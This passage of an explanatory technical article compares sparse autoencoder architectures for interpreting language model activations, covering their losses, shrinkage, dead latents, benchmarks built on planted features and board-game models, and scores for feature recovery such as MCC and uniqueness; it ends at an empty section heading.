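# Comparing sparse autoencoder architectures on benchmarks with known features

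## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and why test it on features known in advance?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, into pieces that people can interpret. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). The activation is a vector in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing.

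Researchers have proposed many sparse autoencoder architectures and have mostly ranked them by how accurately they reconstruct activations from a given number of directions. Accurate reconstruction does not show that the directions are right. To check that, researchers need cases where they already know the right directions, or at least what the directions should represent, such as artificial data or models trained on board games.

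### Features and superposition

The method rests on an assumption that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate it with the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Each such direction is a feature. A feature fires on an input if it is present there, and it can fire strongly or weakly. An activation a is then

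a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N

where each d is a feature's direction, with length 1, and each c is the strength of its firing, which is zero for most features on any one input.

If a network had no more features than dimensions, it could place them all at right angles, and anyone who knew the directions could read each feature separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Features that aren't quite perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one fires, those that overlap with it appear to fire slightly too. Features that fire rarely seldom interfere. In the paper's opening demonstration,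 a toy network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features fired often, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Because of superposition, an autoencoder for this purpose has to be both wide and sparse. It needs more directions than the activation has dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a combination of them. Requiring that only a few directions be active narrows the choice.

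### Encoding and decoding

The autoencoder works in two steps:

f = s(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_dec from the activation a, multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc, adds a second constant vector b_enc, and applies a function s that sets most of the entries to zero. This produces a vector f with one entry for each latent, or hidden unit. The decoder then multiplies f by a matrix W_dec and adds b_dec back, which gives the reconstruction â. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, the columns together are the dictionary, and the number of latents is the autoencoder's width. Training adjusts the matrices and constant vectors to make â close to a while keeping f sparse. Architectures differ mostly in s and in how they enforce sparsity, either by penalizing active latents or by fixing how many are active.

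Much of the literature also calls the latents "features". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use separate words for latents and true features. The distinction matters because the autoencoder is trained without reference to the true features, so a latent may match one of them, a mixture of several, or none.

For example, a plane can hold three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose an autoencoder has learned these directions perfectly, so they are both the columns of W_dec and the rows of W_enc. Both constants are zero, and s is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the second feature fires, with strength 5, the activation is (−3, 4). Its products with the three encoder rows are −3, 5 and −1.4, so after the ReLU f is (0, 5, 0), and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4). The reconstruction is exact because the interference from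 the other two features happened to be negative, so the ReLU removed it.

If the first and second features both fire with strength 5, the activation is (5, 0) + (−3, 4) = (2, 4), the three products are 2, 2 and −4.4, and f is (2, 2, 0). The correct two latents are active, but each has the value 2 instead of 5 because the two directions point partly against each other. The reconstruction is (0.8, 1.6) instead of (2, 4).

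Three directions in a plane overlap far more than the feature directions in a real network would. We can measure overlap by taking each feature's absolute cosine similarity with the nearest other feature (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for directions along the same line) and averaging over all features. This average is 0.6 in the example. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports about 0.15 for 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions.

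### Sparsity, reconstruction and the frontier

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. In the example, one latent was active on the first activation and two on the second, so L0 is 1.5.

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

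An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than outputting the mean activation every time. The example's squared errors are 0 and 7.2, which average 3.6. The two activations have a mean of (−0.5, 4), and each lies 2.5 from it, so the denominator is 2.5², or 6.25. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 3.6/6.25, or about 0.42.

Loss recovered asks instead how much the errors matter to the network itself. The experimenter runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. With H_orig for the loss of the intact model, H_rec for the loss with the reconstruction and H_0 for the loss when zeros replace the activation,

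loss recovered = (H_rec − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that loss recovered is 0% for an autoencoder that always outputs zeros and 100% for a perfect one. This scale can make reconstructions look better than they are. If a model's loss were 3.0 intact, 11.0 with zeros and 3.4 with reconstructions, loss recovered would be 95%, although the loss had risen by more than a tenth. Artificial activations don't come from a language model, so explained variance has to be used instead.

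An autoencoder can usually reconstruct its input better by using more active latents, so reconstruction and L0 should be judged together. If one autoencoder reaches an explained variance of 0.80 with an L0 of 80, and another reaches 0.70 with an L0 of 20, these results don't show which has the better architecture. Researchers can compare autoencoders only at equal L0 or by using whole curves. To draw a curve, they train one architecture many times at different sparsity settings and plot reconstruction against L0. The best reconstruction the architecture reaches at each L0 forms its reconstruction-sparsity frontier. An architecture is better on this measure if its frontier is above the other's at every L0.

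A fair comparison has to account for differences in sparsity and training computation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced their curves by varying the weight of the sparsity penalty. Their new design took up to 50% more computation to train, so they gave the older one 50% more latents to compensate. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for autoencoders trained on language models, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend training at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. Many other scores also change with L0, so at a single setting a difference in sparsity can look like a difference in quality.

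### Why a good position on the frontier is only indirect evidence

There is a reasonable case for trusting the frontier. When only a few latents are active, any latent that points in the wrong direction should make the reconstruction much less accurate, so good sparse reconstruction should mean that the latents line up with the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) state this premise and then test it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

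The example in the plane shows a way around this. If we replace the latent for the first feature, (1, 0), with one that points along (2, 4), the sum of the first two features, then with a suitable encoder the autoencoder can rebuild each activation exactly with a single latent. L0 falls from 1.5 to 1 and explained variance rises from 0.42 to 1, but the dictionary now contains a blend in place of a true feature. A better encoder would also correct the magnitudes under the correct dictionary, but that dictionary would still need two latents for the second activation, so the blend would still be sparser. The blend does badly only on inputs where the first feature fires without the second, so training will do little to discourage it if such inputs are rare.

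In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight into the model. They conclude that the curve is necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. It may not even be necessary, since the correct dictionary scored worse in the example, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from artificial data that such plots can lead researchers to discard a correct autoencoder.

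With a language model, nobody could detect the substitution, because nobody has a list of the model's true features or an agreed definition from which to make one. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, though they admit that it is slightly circular. They want "cat" and "car" to count as features and "cat + car" to count as a mixture, a distinction that is lost when a latent blends the two.

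Researchers have relied on proxies, such as the frontier itself or the accuracy of simple classifiers built on a few latents. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), progress comes from small changes to a penalty or an activation function. Researchers judge each change by the proxies, and later work builds on whichever variant won. If the proxies misrank the variants, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

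### Planted data

The most direct remedy is to generate the activations synthetically. The experimenter chooses a set of feature directions, decides which are active in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up. The autoencoder trains only on these sums. The experimenter can then compare its dictionary with the chosen directions, and each latent's activations with those of the feature it seems to match. In the standard configuration of *SynthSAEBench*, about 34 of the 16,384 features are active per sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing it with an autoencoder that has only 4,096 latents, arguing that autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

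The benchmark is meant as a lower-bound test. Its planted features are linear directions by construction, which is the case sparse autoencoders are designed for, so an architecture that fails here is unlikely to work on a real network. Success shows only that an architecture can work if the data resemble what the experimenter generated, not that it will work on a real network.

Planted data lose realism because the experimenter has to guess at that recipe. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how much they overlap. Some concepts may not be linear directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model. The guesses vary a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, while the main toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* have 5 or 50 features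 at right angles, with no superposition. An architecture's rank may well depend on the recipe used.

### Models that play board games

A model trained on game transcripts is a real network whose activations nobody designed, and the rules of the game supply a list of facts it should track. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained such a model, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from a list of Othello moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen did the same for chess, using 16 million human games written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Neither model receives the rules or a picture of the board.

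A fact about the board belongs on the list only if the model represents it, and researchers have checked this in two ways. The first is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels to predict a fact from the activations. For Karvonen's eight-layer model, the best probes classify the contents of a square correctly 99.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the same network with random weights. The second is intervention, in which Karvonen erased a piece from the model's activations without changing the move text. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed from 41.0% to 90.4%, so the model uses the representation when it chooses a move.

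Choosing the right list of features still takes some work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that linear probes for black, white and empty squares in Othello-GPT reach about 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, reach 99.6%. Both lists describe the same board, but the network stores it in terms of the second.

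Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned chess and Othello into a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The benchmark uses board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts about a position, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Chess has 768 of these, from twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares, and Othello has 128, from two colours of disc. For chess they also chose some strategic properties to add, such as the presence of a pin. They took activations only from the token just before White's move, so that "white" and "mine" always refer to the same pieces.

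For games, the list of known features is incomplete, because it includes only what researchers thought of and the models represent other things too. Karvonen found that his chess model estimates the skill of the players: a probe separates weak from strong ones with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% on a model with random weights. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes which discs the latest move has flipped, and that late in the game it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. An autoencoder gets no credit for latents that represent such things, so a low score may reflect a gap in the list. The rules of the game also determine only when a property holds, not which direction represents it or whether it has its own direction. A latent that fires for a common arrangement of several pieces might be a real unit of the model's representation and still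 match no single entry on the list.

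## How do the sparse autoencoder architectures differ?

The architectures share the decoder and, in nearly every case, the encoder's linear step, W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc. The number that this step gives each latent is called its pre-activation, written π. The architectures differ in the function s that comes next and in the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The general form of the loss is

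loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes latent activity, and its weight λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. L_aux is an auxiliary term that some designs need to train properly. Most newer designs address a specific defect in an older one.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The oldest of these designs applies the ReLU function to the pre-activations and penalizes the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 norm:

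loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

This sum, the L1 norm, is a substitute for the number of active latents, which is what researchers care about. Training adjusts each parameter by following the slope of the loss, but the number of active latents has no useful slope because it jumps by one when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else. The L1 norm has a constant slope, so it is easy to train with.

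Halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the length of the decoder's columns halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training usually prevents this by holding every decoder column at length 1.

A more serious side effect is that the penalty depends on how strongly a latent fires as well as on whether it fires. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and its feature fires with strength a. The best value f for the latent minimizes

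(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, f is 1.8. Raising the latent to the correct value would remove a squared error of 0.04 but add 0.08 to the penalty, so training leaves it at 1.8. Every active latent shrinks by the same amount, which distorts weak firings the most. A strength of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and a strength below 0.2 becomes 0.

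This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure it with the relative reconstruction bias γ, the number to divide all the reconstructions by to bring them as close as possible to the original activations. A value of 1 means no bias, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. In the example, γ is 1.8/2, or 0.9. On a one-layer language model, they found γ was below 1 for ReLU autoencoders and fell further as λ increased.

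ReLU has another weakness, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates with a toy model. Because features overlap, a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Suppose it is 2 when the feature fires and 0.3 when only overlapping features fire. ReLU outputs the 0.3, a false detection that raises L0. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.3 removes the false detection but also reduces the correct value from 2 to 1.7, so no choice of bias fixes both problems.

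### Gated autoencoders

A ReLU encoder both detects which features are present and estimates how strongly they fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that only detection needs a sparsity penalty, so they gave each job its own path through the encoder:

π_gate = W_gate(a − b_dec) + b_gate

f = 1[π_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(a − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is the gate, which is 1 for each latent with a positive π_gate and 0 for the rest. The second factor supplies the magnitude. To save parameters, each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. A gated autoencoder therefore has only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU autoencoder.

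The gate is hard to train because it is a step with no slope. The loss works around this by using the positive part of π_gate in two extra terms:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ ReLU(π_gate) + ‖a − â_frozen‖²

The middle term is an L1 penalty on the gate path alone. By itself it would close every gate, so the last term penalizes the gate path for poor reconstruction. In that term, â_frozen is the reconstruction produced by feeding ReLU(π_gate) through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy lets the term train the gate without changing the decoder's directions to fit gate values that the L1 penalty has shrunk. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the copy, the frontier got worse.

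The gated design removed the shrinkage bias, with γ close to 1. To test whether this explained its better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, the researchers took a trained ReLU autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This also removed the shrinkage, but it closed only a small part of the gap to the gated autoencoder. They concluded that most of the gain came from learning better directions. This is encouraging for feature recovery, which depends on the directions, but the experiment only showed that they were better for sparse reconstruction.

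### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which can leave the ReLU encoder as it is and replace the L1 penalty with

λ Σ f^p

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, f^p approaches 1 for every active latent, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. When p is small, the penalty is almost flat at high values, so it barely shrinks strong latents. In the one-latent example, minimizing (2 − f)² + 0.4f^0.2 gives f ≈ 1.98 instead of 1.8. The penalty is steep near zero, so it switches weak latents off. A feature of strength 0.3, which the L1 penalty reduces to 0.1, now gives exactly 0.

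Training with a low p from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so Karvonen and colleagues kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2 by the end.

Changing p also changes the size of the penalty. A latent with the value 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum when p is 1 but about 0.4 when p is 0.2. With a constant λ, the penalty turned out to be far too weak early in training. They therefore rescale λ whenever p changes:

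λ_new = λ_old × (Σ f^p_old) / (Σ f^p_new)

Both sums run over the latent values from recent batches (groups of inputs that the autoencoder processes together). The total penalty is the same just before and just after each change, although it can drift over the course of training. Rescaling makes the method slightly less effective at reducing shrinkage. In the one-latent example, λ would rise from 0.4 to about 0.66, and f would settle at about 1.96.

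On chess and Othello, p-annealing reduced the reconstruction bias about as much as gating did, and both did better than the plain L1 penalty. Karvonen and colleagues report γ for each game but not for each architecture. It was about 0.98 for the chess autoencoders and about 0.80 for the Othello ones, and they suggest that the difference may come from the models or the data. The one-latent formula doesn't apply exactly to their ReLU baseline, because that baseline's loss uses the length of the error instead of its square.

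P-annealing changes only the penalty, so it also works with other encoders. Karvonen and colleagues combined it with gating by applying the same penalty to the gate path.

### JumpReLU autoencoders

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ:

f = π if π > θ, and 0 otherwise

A threshold of 0.5 solves the earlier problem with overlapping features, since it blocks the false 0.3 and passes the correct 2 unchanged. The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly:

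loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This is an L0 penalty. In the one-latent example, switching the latent on adds λ to the loss and leaving it off adds a², so the best solution is to output the full value of a whenever a exceeds √λ (0.63 for λ = 0.4). The penalty doesn't depend on the size of an active latent, so it causes no shrinkage.

A gated autoencoder whose two paths share their directions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU autoencoder, but the two learn their thresholds differently.

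On any single input, a tiny change in θ almost never switches a latent on or off, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. Averaged over many inputs, the loss does have one. Raising the threshold slightly turns the latent off on the few inputs where its pre-activation was only just high enough. Each of these saves λ in penalty and changes the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the resulting slope from inputs whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold. In practice, they replace the missing derivatives with respect to θ with pseudo-derivatives:

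- for the latent's value: −(θ/ε) K((π − θ)/ε)
- for the count of active latents: −(1/ε) K((π − θ)/ε)

K is 1 when its argument is between −½ and ½, and 0 otherwise. The width of the window, ε, is called the bandwidth. With θ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, only pre-activations between 0.4995 and 0.5005 affect the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across language model activations scaled to a standard size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 1.0 on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, so a bandwidth that works on language model activations may not work on planted data.

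The penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights receive their training signal from the reconstruction error alone.

λ determines L0 only indirectly, so finding the value that gives a chosen L0 can take many training runs. *Jumping Ahead* includes a variant that penalizes the squared relative distance from a target L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use a controller that raises λ during training when L0 is above the target and lowers it when L0 is below. They apply it to ReLU autoencoders as well, which lets them compare architectures at equal L0.

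### TopK autoencoders

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty altogether. Their encoder, which revives an idea from 2013, keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc(a − b_dec))

The main loss is just ‖a − â‖². L0 equals k by construction, so researchers can choose it in advance.

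Without a penalty there should be no shrinkage, and Gao and colleagues tested this. They ran a trained encoder, recorded which latents were active, and searched for the values of those latents that gave the best reconstruction while keeping the decoder fixed. For ReLU autoencoders, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. For TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and were neither upward nor downward on average. As in the experiment with gated autoencoders, correcting the values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK.

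Gao and colleagues also had to deal with dead latents, which stop firing during training and then receive no signal that could revive them. The problem gets worse as autoencoders get wider. They mention an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions.

They used two remedies. They started training with the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction that it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

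1. Compute the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, e = a − â.
2. Among the dead latents, select those with the largest pre-activations. The usual number is 512.
3. Decode these latents alone to get ê, an attempt to reconstruct the missing part.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32.

Dead latents then receive a training signal to reconstruct what the live latents do not. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

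Other designs handle dead latents differently. Gated autoencoders with the original L1 penalty need resampling, which resets dead latents at intervals. Rajamanoharan and colleagues could drop resampling after they weighted each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column. Their JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without an auxiliary loss. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in ReLU autoencoders as long as they increased the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training. A dead latent can't detect any feature, so an architecture with many of them may score badly on feature recovery because of poor training rather than its design.

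TopK autoencoders can also become too specialized for the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents a trained autoencoder kept, reconstruction improved until slightly above the original k and then became much worse. Training on a weighted sum of the losses at k and 4k fixed this but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

The main limitation is that every input gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this is probably not the best choice, and that it would be better to fix only the average number of latents per input.

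### BatchTopK autoencoders

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the TopK limit to a whole batch instead of to each input. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the batch. The average is still k per input, but individual inputs can have more or fewer. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the auxiliary term.

The table shows the difference for two inputs and three latents, with k = 1.

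| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 and 0.9 |
| Second | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | nothing |

Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the true strengths of three features. The total squared error is then 0.95 for TopK and 0.78 for BatchTopK, so BatchTopK reconstructs better at the same L0. To do so, it keeps no activations for the second input and misses a feature there that TopK detects, but it detects a feature in the first input that TopK misses. Whether this trade-off helps feature recovery depends on how often features fire weakly and on how a benchmark counts missed features.

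Bussmann and colleagues confirmed that the number of active latents in their autoencoders varies between inputs. Some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which carries little information.

Pooling makes a latent's value depend on the other inputs in the batch, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the pooling with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest activation kept in each of many batches (0.9 in the batch above), average these values, and set every pre-activation below the average to zero.

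With the fixed threshold, a BatchTopK autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one threshold. A ReLU autoencoder is the case where the threshold is zero. Gated autoencoders with shared directions also have this form, so after training most of these designs consist of a linear encoder followed by a cutoff. Their encoders can express much the same functions, so if they recover different features, the main reason must be how training sets the directions and thresholds.

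### Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders

Two more designs appear in the benchmarks as comparators, partly because on artificial data their ranks for reconstruction and for recovery are very different.

A Matryoshka autoencoder changes the loss. It reconstructs each activation several times, first with only a small group of its latents and then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones, and the loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents as the groups. The first group has to reconstruct as much as it can without the other latents, which encourages its latents to represent common, general features. The nested loss works with different activation functions, and their version uses BatchTopK. It had many dead latents at low L0, and a separate auxiliary loss for each group reduced the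 number but did not eliminate them.

A matching pursuit autoencoder has no encoder matrix and chooses its latents one at a time. It first finds the decoder direction whose dot product with the activation is largest, records that product as the latent's value, and subtracts the direction, scaled by that value, from the activation. It then repeats this on what remains, for k steps in total.

In the earlier example in the plane, the activation (2, 4) was the sum of two features, each with strength 5, and the ReLU encoder gave both latents the value 2. Matching pursuit computes the same two products in its first step, and they are equal. If it selects the first latent, that latent gets the value 2 and (0, 4) remains. The second latent then gets the value 3.2, its product with this remainder. The squared error is 5.76, compared with 7.2 for the ReLU encoder, because the second step uses what the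 first left over. This makes the encoder more flexible than a linear one, and its training loss is again only the reconstruction error.

### What the original papers reported

The designers of each architecture argued for it mainly by comparing frontiers. The table gives their results in order of publication.

| Design | Reported by | Models and widths | Result at equal sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
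| Gated | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B | At many sites, half the L0 of ReLU for the same loss recovered |
| TopK | Gao and colleagues | OpenAI language models; 32,768 latents | Better than ReLU, about equal to gated |
| JumpReLU | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B; about 131,000 latents | Better than gated, equal to or slightly better than TopK |
| p-annealing | Karvonen and colleagues | Chess and Othello models; 4,096 and 8,192 latents | Better than ReLU, about equal to gated |
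| BatchTopK | Bussmann and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, 3,072 to 24,576 latents; Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents | Better than TopK; mixed against JumpReLU |

The large gain came with moving away from ReLU and L1, and the later differences are small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues themselves call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over the methods in use at the time. The comparisons used different models and widths, and the people who ran them had designed one of the architectures being compared, so the table doesn't establish a single ranking.

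Even within one paper, the ranking of architectures can depend on how reconstruction is measured. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on both squared error and the increase in the language model's loss. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error at all three sparsity levels (16, 32 and 64 active latents). It also increased the model's loss less at 16, but JumpReLU did better on loss at 32 and 64.

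Part of ReLU's disadvantage may have little to do with its dictionary. A ReLU autoencoder tends to have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced the gated autoencoder, conceded that removing these latents after training might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a light L1 penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes works better than training with a heavier penalty. Such fixes improve the tradeoff between L0 and reconstruction without changing any of the autoencoder's directions.

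An architecture can also reach a better frontier by using undesirable latents. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders do, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They are rare, making up less than 0.06% of all latents in the JumpReLU experiments. Still, Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that gated autoencoders are already close to the best frontier possible without such latents, and that removing them from JumpReLU would reduce its advantage.

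### Which designs are in use

BatchTopK and JumpReLU were the leading general-purpose designs in 2026. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call both state of the art and find them nearly equivalent.

Recent applications fit this description, although a few examples can't show how common each design is. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how long features stay active in a language model, uses BatchTopK with a fixed threshold at inference for all of its autoencoders. *VFUSE* (2026) does the same with protein data. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) also uses BatchTopK, but with resampling instead of the auxiliary loss.

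The other designs are still in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses JumpReLU with the L0 penalty. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses plain TopK, on the grounds that it is easier to train than ReLU and reconstructs better. ReLU with L1 remains the usual baseline in benchmarks.

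## How is the recovery of a known feature measured?

When researchers plant the features in the data, they can score an autoencoder's directions and activations separately. For board games, they know only when each property holds, so they have to score the autoencoder by when its latents fire.

### Comparing directions

The simplest score finds the closest latent to each feature. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) used it in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early study at the company Conjecture. Write d_i for the direction of feature i and w_j for the decoder direction of latent j, both with length 1. With N features,

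mean max cosine similarity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j (w_j · d_i)

Korznikov and colleagues compute the same best cosine for each feature and count the features that score above 0.8. This cutoff is fairly lenient. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, a latent pointing along 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂ has a cosine of 0.8 with the first feature, even though 36% of its squared length comes from the second.

Only latents that are the best match for some feature affect the score. Sharkey and colleagues found that dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the true one recovered the planted features almost completely. In the largest of these, at least seven eighths of the latents had no effect on the score. A high score means that the dictionary contains the features, but a latent chosen at random may still match none of them.

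Averaging over latents instead of features can give a different number. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which compares autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, notes that best-match similarity is not symmetric, since one direction of comparison yields 768 values and the other 1,536. Suppose there are three perpendicular features, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and three latents, two pointing along d₁ and one along d₂. Each latent matches a feature perfectly, so the average over latents is 1.0. The best-match similarity for d₃ is 0, so the average over features is 0.67.

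The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents double counting by pairing each latent with at most one feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, take it from the literature on independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. For L latents and N features,

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × the largest possible value of Σ |w_j · d_i| over one-to-one pairings

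A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing of latents and features with the highest average cosine. Matching the closest pair first can give a lower average. If one latent has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two features, and another has cosines of 0.7 and 0 with the same two features, taking the 0.8 first leaves the second latent with 0, for an average of 0.4. The best pairing uses the 0.6 and the 0.7, for an average of 0.65.

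Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score called uniqueness. They find the closest feature to each latent, count how many different features appear, and divide by the number of latents:

uniqueness = (number of distinct closest features) / L

The table applies these scores to three small dictionaries, again with three perpendicular features.

| Latent directions | Average best match per latent | Average best match per feature | MCC | Uniqueness | Features with a cosine above 0.8 |
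|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁, d₁, d₂ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |
| (d₁ + d₂)/√2, d₃, d₃ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂, 0.8d₂ + 0.6d₃, 0.8d₃ + 0.6d₁ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |

In the second dictionary, one blended latent is the best match for both d₁ and d₂. The average per feature counts it twice, while MCC counts it once. The third dictionary has the highest MCC and perfect uniqueness, but all of its latents are blends. A dictionary that recovers most features exactly and misses the rest can have the same MCC as one that recovers every feature partly, so it helps to also see the distribution of cosines or the number of cosines above a cutoff.

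Dividing by the smaller of L and N makes MCC lenient when the sizes differ. With fewer latents than features, an autoencoder can score 1 while missing most of the features. The recommended width for *SynthSAEBench* is a quarter of the number of planted features, so at least three quarters of them are left out of the score. With more latents than features, the surplus latents don't count. Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.95 for an autoencoder with 160 latents and 80 planted features, and half of those latents were not matched to any feature.

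The absolute value in the formula gives full credit to a latent that points exactly opposite to its feature. This makes sense for the planted data of Song and colleagues, where firing strengths can be negative. But a ReLU latent can't subtract its direction, so representing such a feature takes two latents pointing in opposite directions, and MCC credits only one of them.

Uniqueness doesn't measure how close the matches are. If 4,096 latents pointed in random directions and each was equally likely to be closest to any of the 16,384 features in *SynthSAEBench*, they would match about 3,600 different features, for a uniqueness of about 0.88. Some trained autoencoders on the benchmark score lower. Uniqueness is useful for detecting duplicates, but only alongside a score that measures match quality.

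### Comparing firings

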